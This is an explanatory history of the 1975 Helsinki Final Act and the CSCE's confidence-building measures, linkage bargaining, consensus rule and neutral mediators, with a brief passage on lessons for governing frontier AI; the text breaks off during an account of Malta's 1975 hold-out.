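# The Helsinki process and the Stockholm confidence-building measures, and what they offer for governing advanced AI

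## What were the Helsinki process and its confidence-building measures?

The Helsinki process, formally the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), was a series of conferences at which the states of Cold War Europe, the United States and Canada negotiated rules for coexisting. Preparatory talks began in November 1972, and the participants signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. Follow-up meetings continued until the early 1990s, when the participants turned the series into a standing organisation, known since 1995 as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The military side of the process consisted of confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are agreements to be open about military activity, such as by giving advance notice of large exercises, in order to reduce the fear of surprise attack.

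### Europe around 1970

The American-led NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other across Europe. The line between them ran through Germany, which had been two states since 1949, each with large foreign armies on its soil. The victors of 1945 had never signed a peace treaty with Germany, so several of Europe's post-war borders, including Poland's western border, still lacked a final settlement.

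Both alliances trained big formations close to that line. An army assembled for an exercise has already left barracks, brought up fuel and set up its field headquarters, which is much of what an attacker must do. The worry that an exercise could lead to an attack had a recent precedent. In the summer of 1968 Warsaw Pact forces held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia, and in August they invaded it.

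Relations between the blocs nevertheless eased from the late 1960s, in a period usually called détente, French for a relaxation of tension. The two sides kept competing but negotiated limits. The U.S. Department of State's introduction to the *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* traces the idea of a European security conference to 1954, when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed an all-European treaty that would preserve the status quo and give the United States only observer status. NATO's members responded over the following years with conditions: full participation for the United States and Canada, human rights and human contacts on the agenda, a peaceful arrangement for Berlin, and separate talks on cutting forces in Central Europe. Preparatory talks could start once the two sides had settled these points.

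### Thirty-five states and three baskets

Every European state except Albania took part, along with the United States and Canada. Of the 35 signatories in 1975, fifteen belonged to NATO and seven to the Warsaw Pact. The other thirteen included states as small as Monaco and the Holy See. The neutral and non-aligned states (N+N) in this group formed a loose caucus, with Austria, Cyprus, Finland, Malta, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia at its core. Each state had an equal say, and decisions were adopted only if none objected.

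Diplomats sorted the subjects into groups called baskets. Basket One covered security and included the first CBMs and ten principles of conduct between states. Basket Two covered co-operation in economics, science, technology and the environment. Basket Three covered humanitarian matters, including contacts between people across the divide, information, culture and education. Roughly speaking, the East gained recognition of existing frontiers in return for giving the West commitments on human rights.

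*The Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975), the CSCE's founding text, is not a treaty, and its drafters took care to make that clear. Its closing clauses describe it as "not eligible for registration under Article 102" of the United Nations Charter. That article requires UN members to register their treaties, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body. The participants later called commitments of this kind "politically binding", meaning that a government accepts them in public and other governments may reproach it for breaking them, but no court can enforce them. Some of the content was already law, because the UN Charter had long forbidden the threat or use of force. The rule on announcing military manoeuvres had no such backing, and the Final Act describes it as resting on "a voluntary basis".

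No court could enforce the commitments, so any pressure to keep them had to come from publicity and further meetings. The signatories agreed to publish the full text in their own countries and to hold follow-up meetings, where they would review how each state had carried out the Final Act and negotiate further steps. The Final Act scheduled only the first meeting, in Belgrade in 1977, and left any others to be arranged there. The process had no headquarters. Meetings rotated among the participating states, and the host country supplied the secretariat. Between the main reviews, experts met on narrower subjects, such as the peaceful settlement of disputes (Montreux, 1978) and scientific co-operation (Hamburg, 1980).

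The lack of an organisation may have helped. Tanner (2025), in *European Security in Flux*, argues that the CSCE achieved its breakthroughs because it was a flexible diplomatic process that moved East–West diplomacy beyond purely Soviet–American channels and gave smaller states a part in it. Tanner, a retired Swiss ambassador who advised the OSCE's Secretary General, is a sympathetic judge, but the second follow-up meeting supports his argument somewhat. It opened in Madrid in November 1980, less than a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and continued through the imposition of martial law in Poland. After almost three years, it ended in 1983 with a mandate for new military talks.

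After the Cold War, the Charter of Paris of 1990 gave the CSCE a secretariat and other standing institutions, which turned it "from a diplomatic process into an international organisation" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2021). The participating States decided to rename it the OSCE at a summit in Budapest in 1994. It now has 57 participating States. Agence France-Presse describes it as one of the few international forums where Russia still sits beside Ukraine and its Western allies (*L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence*, Noovo Info, 2026).

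### Common security

Common security is the idea that rivals who can destroy each other are safe only if each takes the other's security into account. A state that arms or deploys forces purely for its own protection may frighten its opponent into a response that leaves both worse off. The phrase entered political debate through a commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, which adopted its report, *Common Security*, on 25 April 1982. *Policies for Common Security* (1985), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that no country can obtain security in the long run by deciding alone about its own forces, because its security also depends on what potential adversaries do and how they react.

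The Final Act predates the report by seven years, so its drafters cannot have been applying a doctrine that had not yet been named, but they came close to the idea. The text refers to "the indivisibility of security in Europe" and to a link between the security of each state and that of the continent as a whole. If a state's safety depends partly on how its rival interprets its actions, it needs a regular way to make those actions clear and a place where states can ask about unclear ones. A permanent forum with agreed military openness provides both, and in that sense one can call it the institutional form of common security. The fit is only partial, because Palme's commission wanted common security to replace deterrence (preventing attack by threatening retaliation), while the CSCE states continued to deter one another throughout.

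### How a confidence-building measure works

Suppose a government learns from its satellites and border posts that several hundred tanks are gathering near its frontier. The neighbour may be holding its autumn manoeuvres or about to attack, and for the first few days the two look much the same. The government can mobilise, but that is expensive, and the neighbour will notice and may mistake it for the start of an attack. Or it can wait and risk meeting an invasion with its reservists still at home.

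Some invented figures show how an announcement affects this choice. Suppose an attack on an unready army would do twenty times the harm of a needless mobilisation. The government should then mobilise whenever it thinks the chance of attack is above one in twenty-one, or roughly 5 per cent. If its analysts believe that one in ten such gatherings hides an attack, it mobilises every time, and nine times out of ten it alarms a neighbour who meant no harm.

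Suppose the two states now agree to announce their exercises weeks ahead, and that a peaceful neighbour announces 95 per cent of its drills, while an aggressor would announce 30 per cent of its attack preparations as drills, for cover. The chance of attack then falls to a little over 3 per cent for an announced gathering, so the government can wait. It rises to about 60 per cent for an unannounced one, which gives the government a warning it did not have before. This benefit depends on the aggressor's habits. If an aggressor announced every attack as a drill, the chance of attack after an announcement would return to about 10 per cent, and the notice would be useless. This is why states also wanted to send people to look. The host invited observers to watch the activity, and under the stricter later system another state could send inspectors on demand.

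The Final Act gives the same rationale, citing the dangers of "misunderstanding or miscalculation" where states lack "clear and timely information" about military activities. Its main remedy was advance notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Confidence-building measures like this are meant to prevent wars that start through misjudgment, and they do not restrain a government that has decided on war and does not mind who knows it.

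A 2026 OSCE explanation of its military measures describes how, in 1983, Soviet officials thought a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, might be cover for a nuclear first strike. Soviet forces raised their alert levels, and the OSCE credits luck and back-channel diplomacy with defusing the situation. Historians disagree about how close the episode came to war. An agreement on openness helps only with the activities its definitions cover. The CBMs of the time counted troops on manoeuvre, so they would not have caught Able Archer, a command-post exercise in which headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

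### What sets these measures apart from disarmament

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990 (CFE Treaty) was an arms reduction agreement. It set ceilings on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, and states had to get rid of whatever they held above them. Under a confidence-building measure (CBM), states keep their weapons but tell their neighbours in advance what they plan to do with them. This makes the first step easier, since a government gives up some secrecy but keeps its forces. However, a state can faithfully give notice of its activities while still expanding its arsenal.

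Confidence-building measures (CBMs) differ from treaty verification. Reduction treaties use openness to police a limit, as when inspectors under the CFE Treaty counted equipment against a permitted number. A CBM need not set a limit, because openness is the main thing the parties have promised. If the agreement provides for inspectors, they compare the activity in the field with the notice that announced it.

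The categories partly overlap. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added inspections that the host could not refuse, and it barred the largest exercises unless the host had announced them at least a year ahead, which is a kind of limit. To mark the stricter standard, negotiators lengthened the name to confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs). Tanner treats the earlier measures and the CSBMs as successive generations, the first built on transparency and basic consultation, the second on verification and constraints. Legal form is separate from function. For example, the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, was a full treaty whose purpose was openness. The CSBMs have remained politically rather than legally binding, and their current version is the Vienna Document 2011.

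### Timeline

For the meetings up to 1992 the dates follow the CVCE's *Chronology of CSCE meetings (1972-1992)*, from a research centre in Luxembourg.

- **22 November 1972 – 8 June 1973:** Preparatory talks at Dipoli, near Helsinki, settle the agenda and procedure.
- **3–7 July 1973:** Foreign ministers open the CSCE in Helsinki.
- **18 September 1973 – 21 July 1975:** Diplomats negotiate the text in Geneva.
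- **1 August 1975:** Leaders of 35 states sign the Final Act in Helsinki.
- **4 October 1977 – 9 March 1978:** The first follow-up meeting takes place in Belgrade.
- **11 November 1980 – 9 September 1983:** The second, in Madrid, agrees on a conference about military measures.
- **25 April 1982:** The Palme Commission adopts its report, *Common Security*.
- **17 January 1984 – September 1986:** The Stockholm conference negotiates and adopts the first CSBMs.
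- **4 November 1986 – 19 January 1989:** The third follow-up meeting, in Vienna, authorises further military talks.
- **November 1990:** States adopt the first Vienna Document, the CFE Treaty and the Charter of Paris.
- **24 March – 8 July 1992:** The fourth follow-up meeting takes place in Helsinki, and a summit follows it.
- **1 January 1995:** The CSCE becomes the OSCE.
- **2007:** Russia suspends its part in the CFE Treaty.
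- **2011:** The participating States update the Vienna Document for the last time to date.
- **2014:** Russia annexes Crimea.
- **February 2022:** Russia begins its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
- **4 December 2026:** OSCE ministers end their meeting in Lugano, Switzerland, with no agreement on who will chair the organisation next.

### Why people concerned with AI look at this history

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers produce these models from data in a computation called a training run. The size of a run is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. People who fear a race between states to build ever stronger models see some resemblance to Europe in 1970, when rivals could not read each other's intentions and hurried because the other side might be hurrying. The CBMs of 1975 appeal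 to them because those measures began between adversaries, without a treaty and without requiring anyone to give up a weapon. Training compute might also serve as a threshold for notification, much as the number of troops did. But a training run takes place inside a data centre and produces a model that its owner keeps, whereas military manoeuvres take place in the open and end after a week or two.

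## What did East and West trade in the 1975 Final Act?

The Soviet Union gained a statement by 35 states that Europe's existing frontiers were inviolable. The West gained commitments on human rights, contact between people across the East-West divide and notice of large military manoeuvres. Because any state could block the whole text, neither side could get what it wanted while refusing what the other wanted. Historians often describe the result as a swap of borders for human rights. Morgan (2018) disputes this description in *The Final Act*, arguing that the West did not freeze the status quo, because the Final Act "established the rules for revising it".

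### What each side wanted

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, originally wanted a treaty binding under international law. According to Dometeit, a journalist who draws on the memoirs of the Soviet negotiator Yuri Kashlev, Gromyko hoped the conference would take the place of the missing peace treaty and confirm the new borders and the division of Germany. Poland had an even more direct stake, since its western border, the Oder–Neisse line, ran through land that had been German until 1945. In a diplomatic document from October 1969, published in Bürgisser and Zala's *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE* (2026), the Polish foreign minister worries that Moscow is in such a hurry that it will accept a modest agenda that leaves out border recognition.

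The Soviet government also wanted the West not to challenge its dominance in Eastern Europe. After invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, it had claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger, which became known in the West as the Brezhnev doctrine after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. It also hoped for Western trade, credit and technology, which Basket Two covered. Trade gave the West limited leverage at the conference because Western governments were already lending to the Soviets outside it. In February 1975, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month's talks, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, complained to President Gerald Ford that Britain was giving the Soviets $2.5 billion in credits without tying the money to projects.

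The West Europeans' main demands were in Basket Three. West Germany cared most about families the border had split, and its guidelines of May 1972 called contacts between people the most important visible test of détente. Other Western governments added marriages between citizens of different states, access to foreign newspapers and better working conditions for journalists. They also wanted some military openness in Basket One. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) explains that the allies wanted something concrete in an otherwise declaratory security section and chose measures that would not hamper NATO's reinforcement plans.

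Eastern officials understood the risks of Basket Three. A Polish memorandum of June 1972 warned of "ideological infiltration", and Gromyko told Canada's foreign minister in July 1973 that "wars were not caused by problems of marriages, visas, travel or tourism".

The Americans at first cared much less. State Department historians describe both President Richard Nixon and Kissinger as sceptical of the conference. In August 1974 Kissinger told Ford, who had just taken office, that the United States "never wanted" it and that the text under negotiation was "meaningless". Washington's main business with Moscow was limiting nuclear missiles, and West German officials suspected that it would concede points in Geneva to make progress on missiles. The nine members of the European Community, who met constantly to agree common positions, therefore did much of the West's bargaining. Some West German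 leaders were indifferent too. *A State of Peace in Europe*, Hakkarainen's study based on West German archives, found that in 1973 Chancellor Willy Brandt and his adviser Egon Bahr called the conference the "cultural pages" and regarded talks on cutting troops as the serious business.

### The ten principles

Basket One opens with a declaration of ten principles for relations between the participating states. In the Final Act they run as follows:

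- I. Sovereign equality: every state may choose its own political system and laws, and may join alliances or stay neutral.
- II. No threat or use of force: no consideration can justify an exception.
- III. Inviolability of frontiers: states will not assault one another's frontiers, or demand or seize one another's territory.
- IV. Territorial integrity: states will not occupy one another's land by force, and will not recognise such an occupation as legal.
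- V. Peaceful settlement of disputes, by negotiation, mediation, arbitration, courts or other means that the parties choose.
- VI. Non-intervention in internal affairs, which rules out armed intervention, coercion and help for violent subversion.
- VII. Respect for human rights: states will respect everyone's basic freedoms, among them the freedom to think and to worship as one chooses.
- VIII. Equal rights and self-determination of peoples: all peoples may decide their political status without outside interference.
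- IX. Co-operation among states, with a part for organisations and individuals as well as governments.
- X. Fulfilment in good faith of obligations under international law.

Several of these principles served both sides for opposite reasons. The Soviets wanted non-intervention to protect them from Western criticism of how they treated their citizens. But Principle VI bans intervention between states "regardless of their mutual relations", so it also covers intervention by one ally against another, as had happened in Czechoslovakia. Canadian officials had noticed as early as June 1973 that the draft outline of the principles would contradict the Brezhnev doctrine. Romania, a Warsaw Pact member that kept its distance from Moscow, had valued the language of sovereignty for much the same reason.

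Principle VII, on respect for human rights, was the bigger novelty. Arie Bloed, a former editor of the Security and Human Rights Monitor, argues there that states had never before recognised such respect as a fundamental principle of international law. Hakkarainen counts the separate headings for human rights and self-determination as the Nine's main successes in Basket One. The signatories promised to act in conformity with the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights", which dissidents in the East later quoted to their governments. If human rights had appeared only in Basket Three, the Soviets could have treated them as a matter of visas and family visits. As a principle, they had the same formal rank as the inviolability of frontiers.

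### Inviolable but not unchangeable

West Germany had accepted the existing borders in its 1970 Moscow Treaty with the Soviet Union, but stated in an accompanying letter that it still aimed for a peaceful Europe in which the German nation could regain its unity. Reunification would abolish the frontier between the two German states, so if the Final Act made frontiers permanent, a West German government that sought reunification, even by agreement, would break its word. In April 1973 Bahr told Kissinger that West Germany would stay away from the conference unless the text on borders rested on the same basis as the Moscow Treaty.

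At the preparatory talks, the Soviets demanded a separate principle on the inviolability of frontiers, which they wanted to be the conference's most prominent result. The West Germans wanted to subordinate it to the ban on force, to make clear that it ruled out only violent change. The compromise of June 1973 gave inviolability its own heading, directly after the principle on force, and left the wording of both to be negotiated in Geneva. In October the French submitted a Western draft that put permission for peaceful change inside the principle of inviolability, and the talks stalled over this for months.

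On 5 April 1974 the subcommittee on principles, under pressure to produce something, registered a text on inviolability and wrote the sentence on peaceful change on a separate sheet, to go into one of the principles later. It was the first time the Soviets had accepted an explicit reference to peaceful change. But the West Germans disliked the sentence once it was separated from the text on inviolability, and they spent eleven months on its wording.

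| Date | Origin of the draft | Place of "in accordance with international law" | Contains "only"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 1974 | Geneva subcommittee | Directly after "only" | Yes |
| 26 July 1974 | United States | Start of the sentence | No |
| 26 September 1974 | Gromyko, in New York | After "changed", between commas | Yes |
| 21 January 1975 | United States | Before any mention of frontiers | No |
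| 17 February 1975 | Soviet Union | After "changed", with no comma before it | No |
| 17 March 1975 | West German amendment, registered by the United States | After "changed", between commas | No |

The word "only" turned a permission into a restriction. Its position in the April draft also made conformity with international law a separate condition, besides peaceful means and agreement. A Soviet lawyer could then argue that two German states which agreed to unite had met two conditions but failed the third, perhaps because inviolability was itself part of the law. West Germany held that a change made peacefully and by agreement was lawful for that reason. The Foreign Ministry's lawyers in Bonn concluded that the earlier the reference to law came in the sentence, the better for them.

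Hans-Dietrich Genscher, who became foreign minister in May 1974 and came from Halle in East Germany, took up the matter personally. At a dinner of the American, British, French and West German ministers in Ottawa that June, Kissinger objected to reopening a text that delegates had already registered. Genscher replied that no West German government could sign without a clear reference to peaceful change, and won the others' support. Soon afterwards in Moscow, Gromyko again refused to put the sentence on peaceful change under the principle of inviolability, but indicated that it could go under sovereign equality. Kissinger improvised a new version, which became the American draft of July.

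The Soviets then gave contradictory replies. In October Gromyko disowned the wording he had handed over in New York a month earlier. Then, in February 1975, the Soviets dropped the word "only". When American diplomats in Geneva said the commas seemed to have moved, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Anatoly Kovalev, insisted that they were where they should be. The West Germans asked for one more comma, after "changed". With a comma on each side, the reference to international law reads as a remark about peaceful and agreed changes in general, rather than as a further condition on them. The Soviets agreed to this on 1 March.

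The Final Act puts the sentence on peaceful change in Principle I, which says that frontiers "can be changed, in accordance with international law ...". Principle III, on the inviolability of frontiers, contains no exception, as Gromyko had insisted. But Principle I makes changing a frontier by consent one of the rights of a sovereign state, which is arguably a stronger position than an exception to a ban. Sadigbayli (2022), in *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act*, reads the two provisions together as prohibiting force and any one-sided change of territory. On that reading they do not conflict, since states can still negotiate changes to a frontier that is protected from attack.

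Not everyone in the West thought it had won. Italian diplomats complained that Washington had settled the matter with Moscow without them, and that the result matched the Soviet approach. They also complained that the Americans had treated the question as purely German, although it affected European union too, since states that merged would also change their frontiers. Hakkarainen is more favourable, judging that the sentence left a small opening for German unification. The drafting history supports this, because the Soviets gave up both the restrictive "only" and the punctuation that suited them. It also supports Morgan's description of the Final Act as a set of rules for change, at least on borders.

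### How linkage worked

Negotiators use the term "linkage" for making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. The frontier sentence was a trade within Basket One. Trades between baskets depended on how the conference was organised. The preparatory talks had produced the "Blue Book", twenty pages of recommendations that assigned each agenda item to a committee or subcommittee. Delegates had to address everything in it and could add nothing. In Geneva, one committee worked on each basket, with eleven subcommittees below them and a separate working group on what should follow the conference. More than 400 delegates held 2,341 official meetings over almost two years. They registered agreed passages provisionally and kept disputed words in square brackets, so a delegation waiting for progress in one committee could hold up a text in another.

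The longest of these disputes was over the introduction to Basket Three. The Soviets said they could accept commitments on contacts and information if these respected sovereignty, non-interference and each country's own laws. The West thought this condition would make the commitments meaningless, since a government that refused someone an exit visa could cite its own law on exit visas. In June 1974 Genscher, speaking for the Nine, complained that they had been flexible on the principles but had received too little on human contacts, information and military measures.

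A package presented by the neutral and non-aligned states at the end of July resolved the impasse by balancing Basket Three against the principles. States would carry out the humanitarian provisions subject to sovereignty and non-interference, as the Soviets wished, but also in line with human rights and international obligations. In the final wording, Principle I recognises each state's right to determine "its laws and regulations", so a government could still point to its own laws. But Principle X requires states to exercise that right in conformity with their legal obligations, and to "pay due regard to and implement" the Final Act.

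The declaration also says that all ten principles "will be equally and unreservedly applied", with each read in the light of the others. This denied the Soviets a ranking with inviolability at the top. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Gromyko was still pressing Kissinger on the "correlation of principles" in February 1975. Equality also had a drawback for the West, because a government accused under Principle VII could reply that non-intervention, in Principle VI, counted just as much.

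The West's best source of leverage was Brezhnev's wish to close the conference soon with a summit. From early 1973 he kept urging Western leaders to hurry, and in April he proposed a brief committee stage over the summer and a summit in the autumn. The British ambassador in Helsinki predicted in July that the West could exploit this wish, and it did so for two years. The text on reuniting families, agreed on 2 December 1974, followed many months of Western persistence. The head of the Canadian delegation connected the Soviet concessions of that period with Brezhnev's meetings with Ford and the French president. As late as May 1975, Britain proposed that the Nine use the prospect of a July summit to extract concessions on the points still open, and most of the other members agreed.

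During the negotiations, interest in a follow-up shifted from East to West. The Soviet bloc had first asked for a permanent European body, and the Nine had refused, preferring to wait three or four years before reassessing. By January 1975, Italian negotiators reported that the West had become the more interested side. Western governments now had written commitments that they wanted to check, and the promised 1977 meeting would give them a chance to do so.

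### Did linkage make the deal possible?

The timing suggests that the West won Soviet concessions on Basket Three mainly by withholding the closing summit. In the autumn of 1973 the Soviets were offering little beyond general goodwill on human contacts, and they made concessions when doing so brought the summit closer. On Brezhnev's timetable the conference would have ended before the bargaining over family reunification had properly begun. The wording on borders did less to win these concessions than the usual account of a swap implies. Delegates had registered the text on inviolability in April 1974, while Basket Three was still stuck, and West Germany had conceded the substance in its treaties of 1970.

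Linkage also weakened whenever a member of the coalition got what it wanted. In October 1974 Helmut Schmidt, Brandt's successor, told Brezhnev that West Germany's only vital interest in the conference was the sentence on frontiers, and that he had instructed his delegation to hold back on Basket Three. French officials concluded that once Bonn was satisfied, it would give them little help in pressing for more. The Basket Three demands survived because other governments kept making them.

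Sceptics offer the simpler explanation that Moscow signed because it thought Basket Three was unenforceable. CEPA (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the crude version of the bargain as Soviet frontiers in exchange for "unenforceable promises on human rights", though it adds that judgments are now kinder. Some participants thought along these lines. Schmidt remarked in July 1974 that wishes expressed in Basket Three would certainly not change the Soviet constitution. The Final Act created no court, and the Soviets had secured references to sovereignty in the text.

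This explains why the Soviets could accept the commitments, but not why they haggled over them for two years. A government that considers a promise worthless has no reason to fight over its introduction. A Polish assessment from January 1974 shows that the Eastern side feared Western demands on human rights would serve "anti-communist forces". Both accounts are probably partly right. Linkage put the commitments into the text, and the Soviet leaders signed because they were confident they could manage the consequences at home.

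### The troop talks in Vienna

The same two alliances also negotiated, without baskets, on mutual and balanced force reductions (MBFR) in Central Europe. These talks opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973, six weeks after the Geneva stage began, and the neutral states took no part. The West had made such talks one of its conditions for holding the CSCE at all, but the governments then kept the two negotiations apart. Nixon's guidance of April 1972 was that the relationship between them "should be minimal", and the Soviets did not want arms reductions on the CSCE agenda either. The Vienna talks lasted until February 1989 and produced no treaty.

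The contrast fits the case for linkage, since negotiators at the MBFR talks in Vienna could not offer a delegation that disliked a proposal on troop numbers something it wanted in another field. But it is weak evidence because the tasks were so different. Two governments can sign the same sentence about frontiers and each hope to interpret it in its own way, whereas a ceiling on soldiers requires them to agree on a number. The alliances never even agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact already had in the area. Trading unlike things did not always help, either. In February 1975 Kissinger told Gromyko that Washington was considering an offer to cut nuclear weapons and aircraft as part of an MBFR agreement. Gromyko was interested, but the deadlock continued. The alliances did agree on deep cuts in the CFE Treaty of 1990, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy.

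## How did thirty-five states reach agreement when each had a veto?

The CSCE took no votes. Delegates bargained until nobody was willing to block the text, and a group of states outside both alliances drafted many of the compromises. The method produced very little unless Washington and Moscow both wanted a result.

### The rule and its price

Delegates settled the procedure at Dipoli and wrote it into the Blue Book (the CSCE's *Final Recommendations of the Helsinki Consultations*, 1973). They defined consensus as "the absence of any objection expressed by a Representative" and submitted as an obstacle to the decision. This is an easier test than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a text can let it pass without endorsing it. A government could also record a reservation or its own interpretation, and so disagree without blocking the decision. Changing the rules of procedure also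 required consensus, so a majority could not abolish the veto.

The Blue Book also placed the conference "outside military alliances". NATO and the Warsaw Pact still held their own caucuses, but neither had a seat. Every working group was open to every state, and the chair of each main committee passed daily to the next country in French alphabetical order. The Soviet Union and the United States each paid 8.8 per cent of the costs and Malta paid 0.2 per cent, but all three had the same veto.

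Large states had reasons to accept the consensus rule. The European Community's members preferred consensus to voting. The British ambassador Thomas Elliott noted in a dispatch published by Bürgisser and Zala that the Soviets could expect regular support from only six of the 34 delegations at Dipoli, so they would have lost most votes. Elliott also thought the rule gave neutral countries much more incentive to state their views and stick to them. He watched Soviet diplomats defend their domestic policies, in front of their allies, against criticism from Liechtenstein.

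Agreement required a long negotiation and vague wording. Vladimir Bilandzic, who served in the Yugoslav delegation at Geneva, recalls in the OSCE's *The Making of the Helsinki Final Act* that at one point the draft had more text inside square brackets than outside them. On the last evening the delegates stopped the conference clock so they could claim to have met their midnight deadline.

Consensus also limited what a review meeting could put on paper. Any delegation could criticise another's record without permission, as the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *The Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983) explains, but a concluding document needed everyone's consent. At Belgrade in 1977–78 the Soviets therefore had to listen to months of complaints about human rights, and then kept the subject out of the final text. (The Commission is an American government body made up mostly of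 members of Congress.)

### The neutral and non-aligned states

Eleven participants belonged neither to an alliance nor to the European Community. In *Keine neutralen Vermittler* ("No Neutral Mediators"), a study based on Austrian and Finnish foreign ministry files, Gilde (2011) counts nine of them as members of the neutral and non-aligned (N+N) group: Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Malta, Cyprus, Liechtenstein and San Marino. Spain and the Holy See stayed out. The group took shape in Geneva in 1974, when its members drafted a joint proposal on military confidence-building.

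The neutral and non-aligned states had come for different reasons. Finland wanted to host the talks. In May 1969, less than a year after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, it offered Helsinki and made clear that taking part would not imply recognising East Germany. Austria cared most about human contacts, because many Austrian families had relatives across the eastern border. Switzerland, at first the most sceptical of the neutrals, promoted a scheme for settling disputes peacefully, and Sweden was particularly interested in disarmament. Malta and Cyprus focused on the Mediterranean.

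Yugoslavia, a one-party communist state, could not go as far as the others on human rights and was also wary of military openness. Lundin (2019), who followed the Stockholm talks of 1984–86 as a junior Swedish diplomat, writes in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* that by then only Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were still mediating.

Gilde argues that the neutral and non-aligned states, apart from Yugoslavia, were as Western in their politics and economics as the NATO states, and never hid this. Their advantage was psychological, since either bloc found it easier to accept a proposal from a third party than from its opponent.

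Much of the influence of the neutral and non-aligned (N+N) states came from procedural and drafting work. In January 1973 the Swiss sorted all the proposals at Dipoli into a single document, which let detailed discussion begin. At Belgrade, N+N diplomats ran the informal drafting groups, with Switzerland responsible for the principles, Yugoslavia for the military measures, Finland for Basket Two and Austria for Basket Three. They also circulated "non-papers", unofficial texts that delegations could discuss without formally accepting or rejecting them. Hosting also gave a country influence, but it could impair its judgement. Yugoslavia was so anxious to avoid a failed conference in its capital that it kept promoting drafts after its partners had given up on them.

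In the summer of 1977, the neutral and non-aligned states (N+N) tried to settle a dispute over the agenda for the Belgrade meeting. Britain and the United States had proposed three items: a review of how states had carried out the Final Act, new proposals, and future meetings. The Soviets wanted a single item, copied from the Final Act, that did not clearly separate the review from a general exchange of views. The N+N proposed the same sentence word for word, but used dashes to split it into two paragraphs, one about the past and one about the future. The Soviets rejected that change.

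On 30 June the Swiss tried again, padding the agenda to ten items and placing the divided sentence eighth, while the Austrians circulated a plan for separate working groups on each basket. The next day the Soviet delegate conceded that working groups were possible. Over the next few weeks the N+N negotiated almost all the main compromises, although the Spanish delegation and direct talks between the blocs settled the last points.

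### The Madrid draft

The neutral and non-aligned (N+N) states wrote their most lasting drafts at the Madrid meeting. In January 1981, after six weeks of argument over Afghanistan and human rights, delegations turned to new proposals and put forward more than eighty. France, for NATO, and Poland, for the Warsaw Pact, each proposed a conference on military security. The West would agree to a conference only in return for progress on human rights, which the East resisted. After twenty-two weeks of negotiation, delegations still had not agreed which proposals would go into the concluding document.

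That autumn, eight of the nine N+N states, all except Malta, wrote a complete 33-page draft covering every chapter of the Final Act. Douglas Hurd, a British minister, told Parliament that the delegations had already provisionally agreed much of the wording, especially on economic matters (Hansard, *Madrid Conference*). The N+N therefore had to write new wording only for the disputed parts, and a government that rejected the whole draft would have discarded months of its own work.

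The neutral and non-aligned states presented a draft concluding document at the Madrid follow-up meeting on 16 December 1981, three days after the Polish government had imposed martial law to suppress the Solidarity trade union. Western foreign ministers came to Madrid in February 1982 to condemn the crackdown, and their delegations refused to discuss a concluding document. In March the meeting adjourned until November.

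The draft was still under consideration when the delegations returned. NATO's members put their demands over Poland and Afghanistan into amendments to it instead of writing a new text. The East rejected many of these outright, but the two sides were at least arguing over the same document.

In March 1983 the N+N offered a revised draft. It provided for a meeting of experts on human rights and some improvements for divided families, but not for the separate meeting on human contacts that the Americans wanted. The group's heads of government sent Margaret Thatcher a message appealing for her support and warning that further delay would erode the aims of the CSCE (Margaret Thatcher Foundation archive). Thatcher replied that the draft needed the improvements Western governments had proposed. Her minister Malcolm Rifkind was a little warmer in May, calling the draft "a useful basis on which to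 negotiate" in a written answer (Hansard, 1983).

The Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, whose country was the host, proposed the final compromise on 17 June. It split the remaining differences and included the meeting on human contacts. Spain had joined NATO the year before, so the offer came from a member of the alliance rather than a neutral state. The Soviet Union had adamantly opposed such a meeting but unexpectedly gave way. On 15 July every state except Malta accepted a 38-page document, which included the mandate for the Stockholm conference on military measures.

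### Malta's hold-outs

Malta had done this before. Its prime minister, Dom Mintoff, believed that Europe could not be secure unless the Mediterranean was. Many other governments feared that discussing the Mediterranean would bring the Arab–Israeli conflict into the conference. In the spring of 1975 the Maltese delegation demanded special links with the Arab world and the gradual withdrawal of Soviet and American forces from the Mediterranean. The other delegations assumed that Malta only wanted its position on record, but by the end of June it was threatening to withhold its consent to the entire Final Act. The threat was stronger because Brezhnev badly wanted a summit that summer, while Malta could wait.

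George Jaeger, an American negotiator, describes the response in an oral history, ADST's *Negotiating the Helsinki Final Act Soviet Style* (2021). On the evening of 10 July his Soviet counterpart, Lev Mendelevich, offered to insult the Maltese ambassadors while Jaeger acted friendly, so that they would make concessions out of gratitude. The Maltese conceded nothing and walked out at one in the morning.

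Kissinger and Gromyko were also meeting in Geneva that night. Kovalev, who headed the Soviet delegation, argued for proceeding without Malta. The American ambassador, Albert Sherer, objected that unanimity was so central to the CSCE that breaking it would drive other states to Malta's side.

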